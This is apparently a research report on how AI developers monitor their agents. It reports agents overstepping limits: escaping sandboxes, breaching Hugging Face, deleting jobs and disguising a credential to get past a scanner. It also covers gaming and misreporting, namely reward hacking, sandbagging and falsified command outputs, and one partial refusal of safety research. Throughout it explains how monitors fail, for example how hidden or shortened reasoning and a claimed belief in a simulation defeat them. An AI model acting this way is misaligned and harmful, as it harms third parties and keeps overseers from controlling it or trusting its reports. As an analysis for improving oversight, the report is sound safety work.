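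An advantage of the monitor is that it doesn't depend on invented scenarios, which a model might recognise. Anthropic's completion-only monitor later flagged all three of the same saboteurs in a test of live monitoring.

### Will a model report its own copy?

The tests so far treat a miss as a failure to detect misbehaviour, but a model could also detect misbehaviour by another copy of itself and deliberately not report it. A forum reader raised this concern about OpenAI's use of its latest model as the monitor when the company announced its March results.

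Williams agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it, but on balance he still thought it right to rely mainly on the most powerful models. He said OpenAI also reads every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, and should continue doing so. Part of his reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI was seeing mostly came from agents fixated on completing their task. This reasoning makes sense if the monitor shares this fixation, because the monitor's task is to find misbehaviour. It would fail for a model with goals that extend across its copies.

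Some experimental evidence supports using a strong monitor. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compared agents and monitors by their time horizons, meaning the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that each can reliably do. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two horizons seemed to predict how often the agent completed a hidden side task undetected. An older monitor would therefore probably miss more of these tasks. METR warned that the results were early and the set of tasks small.

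There is little direct evidence on whether monitors collude with the agents they watch. Anthropic ran small tests for this, with reassuring results, but a model wrote the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. If Claude models tend to cover for one another, the grader might have done so too. Anthropic also read some of the monitors' reasoning and believed that they reported everything they had noticed. This is probably better evidence, because a monitor has to notice a problem before it can cover it up, and its reasoning may then mention the problem.

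Other experiments show that models can be unreliable monitors. In the blind audit, one of the two benign models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Neither result measures how often a model would protect its own copy in ordinary use, but both make it hard to assume that a model assigned to monitor will report honestly.

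Using an older model as a second monitor alongside the newest one, as OpenAI does, helps to the extent that the two miss different cases. If each catches 80% of misbehaviour and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second adds only false positives. Models from one company share much of their training, so their misses probably overlap in part, and a monitor from a different developer might add more.

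A developer could test whether models are lenient towards copies of themselves by having two models, A and B, each judge known misbehaviour from both. Suppose A catches 95% of B's cases but 80% of its own, while B catches 75% of A's cases and 80% of its own. A's lower rate on its own cases could partly reflect their difficulty, since B also catches fewer of them. On average, the models catch 85% of each other's cases and 80% of their own. If the effects of monitor skill and case difficulty simply add up, they cannot explain this difference of five percentage points. The difference could still come from blind spots that a model shares with its copies, so researchers would have to read the monitors' reasoning on the missed cases to see whether they had recognised the misbehaviour without reporting it.

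## Experiments on whether an agent's written reasoning can be trusted

Most of the monitors described so far read an agent's chain of thought as well as its actions, and the reasoning often reveals misbehavior. The actions in a badly run experiment look much the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), highly destructive actions usually look incriminating on their own, but a monitor that sees only actions would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from lack of ability.

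The architecture of conventional language models is another reason to expect their written reasoning to be useful. A model produces each token (a word or part of one) by passing the preceding text once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can do in sequence. To do more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so a long plan should leave traces in the chain of thought.

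Monitoring can still fail if the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning the text does not reflect what drives the action. It can also fail if the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, which leaves the monitor only the actions to judge.

One of the summer's break-ins shows how hard it is to diagnose unfaithful reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 made extensive efforts to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. In its chain of thought, it repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although Anthropic found that the environment offered clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account that the model recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if the environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment wasn't real. Anthropic calls this motivated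 reasoning. The model may have "believed" what it wrote, but a monitor that trusted the text would have misjudged the danger.

### Penalising what the model writes

In March 2025 OpenAI published a study showing that reading a model's reasoning helps catch cheating, and that this benefit is easy to destroy. A reasoning model had learned to reward hack while training on coding tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, review the reasoning model's work. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs, because the reasoning model often wrote plainly that it intended to cheat.

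The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost points for reasoning that looked like cheating. This stopped some of the cheating. But with enough training, the model kept cheating and largely stopped writing about it, and the monitor lost its advantage.

OpenAI has since tested the value of written reasoning on a much wider range of tasks. The suite described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, of three kinds:

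- researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether this influenced the answer;
- the agent solves a problem that has few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took;
- the agent's output has a property that researchers can check, such as a reward hack, and the monitor has to predict it.

In these tests too, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, so the 2025 detection result was not limited to one model or to coding. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

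The scores can mislead. OpenAI's summary measure is in effect recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with 95% on both would get a high score, about 0.90, but its 5% false positive rate would produce more false alarms than any company's reviewers could handle. The graders also make mistakes. GPT-5.4 Thinking appeared to have become harder to monitor on two groups of tests, but after reading the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that much of the drop could come from mismatches between the monitor and the grader. OpenAI withdrew the tests that showed the drop, all of one group and part of the other, until it could improve them.

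### Reasoning exposed to the reward calculation

The 2025 study gave developers good reason to keep the chain of thought out of the process that scores the model in training. Anthropic says it works hard to do this because it worries that a model trained on its reasoning would learn to hide that reasoning. But in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic disclosed that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in several training runs and had influenced the training signal.

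| Model | Episodes trained on with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

An episode here is one attempt at a training task. thezvi describes the estimates as lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone.

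The effect of a leak presumably depends on the grader. A program that runs a set of tests would ignore the reasoning. A language model scoring the work might give a lower score if it saw the agent admit to a shortcut, which would unintentionally apply the same pressure as the 2025 experiment. The exposure was much lighter than in that experiment, which deliberately penalized suspicious reasoning, but even 1% of a large training run can include many training examples.

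Redwood Research, one of the non-profits that later examined OpenAI's monitoring, criticised Anthropic's processes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood argues that accidentally training against the chain of thought significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intent to misbehave. It also cites Anthropic's April figure for Mythos Preview, that about 8% of chains of thought were exposed to the reward function. This is higher than the August estimate, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, since the August one counts episodes that Anthropic trained on.

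According to thezvi, Anthropic believes that the leaks substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as measured on SHADE-Arena, but found no evidence that its reasoning had become more unfaithful. These findings are compatible because a model can leave out the incriminating part of its reasoning without writing anything false. It is less certain that the leaks caused the damage, since Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessor, and more capable models may need to write less. Separating the two causes would take two training runs that differed only in whether the leak occurred.

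Anthropic's April safety case for Mythos Preview, the model with the highest estimated leakage, relied on monitors that read the model's reasoning. The monitors did find real misconduct, so the model's reasoning or actions still contained some evidence of it. But high detection rates on older or synthetic transcripts became a less reliable guide to how well the monitors would work on this model.

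Anthropic traced the leak it found that spring to several misconfigurations in its training software. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and rebuilt the system with technical protections against further leaks. According to a news report carried by the trading platform Webull, new controls are meant to bring leakage below 0.1% of episodes. Every model in the table would have missed that target. thezvi argues that the damage to trust extends to all future Claude models, even if Anthropic has fixed the errors. That seems too strong if a later model trains without leaks and does well in tests, though Anthropic has wrongly believed before that its training was free of them.

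### METR's finding and GPT-6 Astra

METR's assessment of early 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. Its main evidence was that none of these companies' most capable models had an architecture that allowed long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. METR also measured how models performed without reasoning on four benchmarks and ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

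METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitors supports the same view. A researcher standing in for an AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent that has to plan in readable text would have a much harder time evading the monitors than the researcher did.

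Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of the same abilities.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | UK AISI |
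| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% | UK AISI |
| The same kind of test, for reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from reasoning alone, when told to evade the monitor | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | OpenAI |

METR had asked whether models need to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, while OpenAI mostly measured how much the written reasoning reveals and how far the model can shape it. Both results can be right, because a model may need written reasoning for a week-long engineering project and still be able to leave a small, easy piece of misconduct out of the text.

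AISI's maths result comes closest to answering METR's question. The range of problems that a model can solve without writing anything down grew more than eightfold in one generation, although AISI warned that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. It found that people could generally still understand Astra's compressed style of reasoning, although more phrases were unclear.

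OpenAI tested whether Astra and Sol could secretly solve a maths problem while working on a software task and conceal the answer in their code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither model could do this undetected, and OpenAI inferred that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. This supports METR's conclusion for work that requires extended thought. But the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, while a monitor in live use has to recognise misconduct that nobody has described to it in advance.

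METR's architectural argument may also need revisiting. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language because the model uses a design called recurrent depth. A model with this design can loop through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more sequential reasoning without producing text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information, which broke the story, for causing undue alarm.

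OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought had not caused it. This doesn't settle whether the architecture helped Astra do more without written reasoning, an ability that OpenAI found to be correlated with control over reasoning. Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

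This changed quickly. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-5.5 Thinking, which controlled 1.7% at the length where Astra controlled 60.9%. Williams's argument that models would give themselves away while planning an attack was reasonable in March but had become much weaker by September.

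### When the monitor can also see the actions

Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's even when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI attributed most of this difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. On others it persisted, partly because Astra justified answers that the researchers had influenced as if it had reached them independently. Running internal agents at higher reasoning effort might therefore make them somewhat easier to monitor, but it would use more compute.

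It would not be a dependable fix. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, because the model rarely did so unprompted. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning-effort settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every one.

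Other tests of sabotage gave similar results. Researchers reconstructed parts of OpenAI's systems and asked Astra to complete a real coding task along with a concealed harmful one, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected weights. Astra was much more likely than Sol to evade monitors that read only the agent's reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that could read everything. OpenAI's production system did less well because Astra sometimes avoided the top priority rating, which pages the security team. The system might therefore record the sabotage without anyone responding in time.

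The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, however, usually missed deliberate underperformance. When researchers asked for wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both models. The monitor's first layer caught almost none of this, even when the prompt did not mention monitoring. This was also true for Sol, so the weakness isn't new with Astra. On software tasks, the same layer caught less than half of Astra's underperformance in the easier conditions and 2.1% when the model was trying to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

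These experiments test ability rather than inclination, because in most of them the researchers told the model to misbehave. OpenAI cited a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks as reassurance about Astra's inclinations. The monitor raised 34 flags at the second-highest severity or above for Astra and 73 for Sol. But it judged misalignment from the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If the share of misbehaviour it caught were only 47% as high for Astra as for Sol, the same amount of misbehaviour in both models would produce those counts.

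The drop in flags is probably at least partly real, because Astra also did better in tests that OpenAI could grade by the model's actions. For example, after meeting a warning or access restriction, Sol tried to work around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Still, the flag count is weaker evidence than it would be if Astra's reasoning were as open as Sol's.

### Evidence that does not depend on the model's account

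Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to the technology site The Stack. The tests support his claim for detecting motives and underperformance. When sabotage changes something, such as by copying a file, the agent's actions are often enough to reveal it, and they are harder to misrepresent than its reasoning.

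OpenAI therefore monitors whole trajectories, and by September it had extended this monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside the company, including during training and evaluation. The layered system it described in October also used activation probes and network logs. Its researchers are investigating training that encourages open reasoning without rewarding concealment.

Several of Anthropic's safeguards on its internal agents don't depend on a truthful chain of thought. It runs its most autonomous agents in sandboxes or behind classifiers, and software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default, and its security team has expanded the records it collects from individual machines. Casar's office pressed the company for evidence from outside the transcripts, which was sensible after Mythos 5 had reached a correct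 conclusion and then reasoned past it.

Such records do little about an agent that quietly does poor research, but comparing its performance across tasks can help. OpenAI used matched coding tasks to show that Astra put in less effort when the work was framed as safety research. These comparisons can reveal a tendency across many tasks, but they can't identify which session an agent spoiled.

OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card does not give a number for that limit.

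## Incidents that monitoring missed, caught late or did not cover

The tests described so far measure how often a monitor flags bad transcripts it is given. No misalignment monitor was reading the transcripts in the most damaging incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of the break-in through a security alarm. Anthropic found similar break-ins by searching old records.

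Monitoring failures can look much the same to the victim but need different remedies. The developer needs better recall if a monitor checked the session and missed the problem, but wider coverage if nobody had switched the monitor on. Sometimes the monitor does raise an alert, but the person who receives it lets the agent continue.

| Case | Misalignment monitoring at the time | Who or what noticed | Delay |
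|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited use under monitoring | OpenAI, by a route it did not describe | Not published |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | None on these evaluations | Hugging Face, then an OpenAI security tool | 8 days from first intrusion to OpenAI's alert |
| Claude's break-ins during third-party evaluations | Mostly samples of transcripts, read afterwards | A search of old transcripts | Up to about seven months |
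| Anthropic's agents on a sensitive cluster | None | Staff, after the agents deleted other jobs | Until the damage showed |
| Claude's partial refusal of safety research | Did not bring it to light | A person reading a notebook | Three days |

### A long-running model and checks on single actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for another way to proceed.

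In one internal evaluation, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The conflicting instructions make the disobedience less striking, though neither set included an instruction to leave the sandbox.

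In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential, and said both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. Anyone reading the session would have seen this, but the scanner only checked each action for a pattern.

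OpenAI says it found these problems because it limited and monitored the model's use, but it does not say which monitor or person noticed them, or how soon. OpenAI then paused internal access to the model, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built new evaluations from the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions during a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

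Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It did not give a detection rate, and the model did not always repeat the same action in the replays.

The severity ratings also look too low. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but this timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines under its owner's account without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Little or no harm followed, but the timeout was luck and shouldn't count as evidence that the monitoring worked.

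Letting the user decide whether to resume is convenient because the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished and may approve a shortcut that a security team would not. Sending the alert to someone else as well would be safer when an action crosses an access boundary.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that account, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI named its models as the source. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.

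The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI ran them without its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability. Most used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

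Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that there had been several chances to stop them.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July alert were still unaware of the board |
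| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, then rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

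The security tools detected the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the first intrusion. Responders worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to move through the network, but the decision that followed was wrong. This may be because ExploitGym is designed to make models hack, so signs of hacking during a run look normal. A responder would see the problem only by checking whether the agent was attacking its assigned target or the company's own network.

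On 5 July OpenAI treated the compromise mainly as a security fault. It removed the shared credential, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported that weakness to the server software's developer. These fixes were necessary, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and still tended to look for workarounds. Minutes after midnight on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, they reached the internet again by another route.

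The delay may also have made the model's behaviour worse. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. It later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and found that probing of infrastructure had increased and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The next version of a model may therefore learn from a problem that goes unnoticed in training.

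Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the episode as a failure to notice and act on several warning signs. OpenAI largely accepts this, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

Agents triggered the 19 July alert by returning to OpenAI's own systems and gaining administrator access to a research cluster. Nothing at OpenAI raised an alarm about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, because the address of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its own investigation.

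OpenAI did not run its misalignment monitors on these evaluations, although it had them on many of its frontier training runs and on a large majority of its internal coding agents. The incident is therefore not evidence that those monitors fail to recognise an attack. It does show that the share of coding agents a company monitors is a poor guide to its coverage of other agents. Some of OpenAI's other agents had fewer safeguards and a task that rewarded breaking in.

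### What METR found in the transcripts

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers 7 to 13 July and draws on about 1,300 transcripts with their raw chains of thought. It shows what a monitor would have had to read, but not whether one would have worked, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

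Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. They usually recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They then read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

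Impossible tasks helped trigger this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A monitor could watch an agent more closely when it has spent a long time on a task that no model has ever completed.

An ordinary chain-of-thought monitor would have had plenty of evidence. One agent called the activity on the board "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join. Others noticed that they were attacking an outside company without authorization and continued anyway. The agents that declined could have provided useful information if they had been able to report what they saw to a person.

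The agents' collaboration is a harder problem for monitors that read one session at a time. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Such a session might look like a clumsy failure on its own, and a monitor would have to connect it to other agents' messages to identify its purpose.

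METR also found that agents had deliberately falsified command outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The agents' target was the automatic scorer, and they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, according to a summary published under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

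OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records. Monitor designers should still plan for what METR found, because reading an agent's actions as well as its reasoning helps only if the records of those actions are accurate. Network logs kept where the agent cannot reach them would provide a check on those records.

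The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for people to read, so METR's investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reviewing model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no specific case of lying but was not confident it would have detected one.

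The number of agents on the board is probably accurate, because a simple text search found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board. The accounts of why agents joined and how capable they were as a group depend much more on the reviewing model's judgement. A company that uses one of its own models to read an incident's transcripts also depends on that model's judgement, with less outside scrutiny.

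### Would a running monitor have prevented it?

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it is a test on a known case. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI had improved its monitors' recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed system benefited from those improvements, this result is weaker evidence of how it would perform against an attack that looks different.

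Paging responders also helps only if they act. A warning on 27 June gave them two weeks to act, but they let the evaluation continue, so a day's warning in July might have changed nothing. OpenAI's new response rule therefore matters as much as the new monitoring. In June, responders could let the run continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, they are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

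The timeline gives an idea of how much time such a rule could save. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. The dataset exposed credentials, which agents had posted on their message board by 05:04. They first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07.

If this upload had triggered the first alert, a pause could still have stopped the agents before they ran commands. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing a problem. If that took the full 30 minutes and the decision to pause took another 30, the pause would have come at about 05:35 at the earliest, more than ten hours before the agents ran commands. The credentials would already have been uploaded, and only a check that blocked the upload could have protected them.

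OpenAI had such checks for its products. It ran its automatic reviewer over a set of the incident's sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another experiment, the tools and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left these protections off because they would interfere with measuring what a model can do.

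That reasoning applies to only some safeguards. A filter that refuses hacking requests would spoil a hacking test, but a monitor that intervenes only when the agent goes beyond its assigned target would leave the measurement largely intact and would also stop the agent from cheating.

### What the figure of 141,006 counts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own evaluation records, where it found that Claude models had broken into real systems. thezvi, writing about the August Risk Report, described this as an evaluation in which the AI had "open unintended access to the internet" 141,006 times. That number is not a count of attacks or of times when Claude used the internet.

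Anthropic says it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The scan did not cover every run with access, because it missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

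In all four incidents, the same outside partner had built the evaluation. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional one's, took user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Mythos 5 published the malicious package described earlier, which 15 systems installed.

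The seven runs each took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow monitor would have had time to intervene. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of such transcripts, and only afterwards. If it had checked a random 1% of transcripts (a figure chosen for illustration), even a perfect monitor would have had about a 93% chance (0.99⁷) of missing all seven runs.

#### A monitor that would have failed

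Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The cybersecurity filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and the classifier that checks autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

The new offline monitors, which rely on the chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that the model's actions did no real harm. Wider coverage would not have helped, because the monitors would have reached the same wrong conclusion after reading the whole session. This incident worried Anthropic the most.

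Anthropic researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual command outputs from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been during its task. A second monitor given the evidence without the agent's interpretation might therefore resist this kind of persuasion. It would miss other things, such as a stated plan to cause harm, so it makes sense only as an addition to the chain-of-thought monitor.

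The episode also led Anthropic to correct its July account, which had called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The human investigators, who were in a hurry, had made much the same mistake as the monitor.

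### Damage and refusals that people found first

Two smaller cases at Anthropic came from ordinary internal work. In one, agents ran without monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff noticed only after the agents had deleted other jobs. thezvi, who lists the case among the August Risk Report's disclosures, describes the agents as unrestricted as well as unmonitored.

A monitor flagged Mythos Preview's accidental deletion of jobs, but a later filter dropped the flag. The sensitive cluster had no monitor, so a better filter would not have helped there.

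People notice deletion because the owner of a missing job will complain. If the agents had copied sensitive material instead, every job would have kept running and nobody would have had a reason to look. A company that discovers its unmonitored agents through the damage they cause should assume that it is finding mainly the cases that visibly disrupt someone's work.

In the other case, Claude partly refused a safety research task that involved finding new misalignment techniques, and a person discovered this three days later by reading a notebook. Refusing can be reasonable, and an open refusal does little harm because the researcher can reassign the work at once. A partial refusal is easier to miss because the agent still delivers some work. A three-day delay is tolerable for one experiment, but it would matter more if colleagues had already used the incomplete result to judge whether a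 model was safe.

Monitors designed to look for sabotage may give poor work a low priority, because it breaks nothing and doesn't clearly violate a rule. Staff at OpenAI noticed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research before any monitor flagged it as misalignment. Having a researcher check the output against what was asked for may still be the best available way to catch this kind of failure.

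### Extending monitoring to evaluations and training

Anthropic's main technical response was the real-time classifier for evaluations, which checks for unexpected internet access, among other things. An internet connection is a fact about the environment, so the classifier has less need to judge whether the model believes it is in a simulation. This may help explain why Anthropic's blocking monitors caught the behaviour that its offline monitors missed, though Anthropic does not say so.

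The company put a similar classifier into the higher-risk training environments that it had paused. Most training has resumed, but some of these environments are waiting for manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic also widened its offline monitoring of internal agents and ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations. In those evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

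The break-ins happened in a partner's environment, which Anthropic's own classifier would not necessarily cover. Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model leaves its scope;
- verify that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, and let the model try to escape under close supervision;
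- confirm that each task can be solved;
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what is impossible.

The last of these is sensible and takes little effort. A model that has been told it has no internet access, and then finds that it has, may reasonably wonder what else is fictional. An instruction not to use the internet remains clear even if the configuration is wrong. The arrangement's weak point is that Anthropic depends on its partners to run the monitoring, and Anthropic's own evaluations show how easily a single configuration error can go unnoticed.

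OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools, but the requirement it announced in August is narrower. It covers training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it also covers all other tool use. Less capable models can fall outside the requirement, although they can also delete a colleague's work.

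A company can't monitor workloads it doesn't know it is running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later it found and shut down another, little-used version. A monitor attached only to known workloads would have missed that version, and a coverage percentage calculated from a list of known workloads would have left it out. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, and it also plans to require safety cases.

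More incidents occurred during training that autumn, including one on 20 September. In the September case that Business Today described, a monitor was running and review of its alert began within three minutes, whereas OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face. This comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it should, because the three minutes are counted from the alert and the eight days from the intrusion.

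The two coding agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring pose a different problem, because the monitoring was in place until they changed it. A log of what each monitor has read, stored where agents cannot edit it, would let staff notice when a monitor stops reading while its agent is still working.

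## What independent reviewers found

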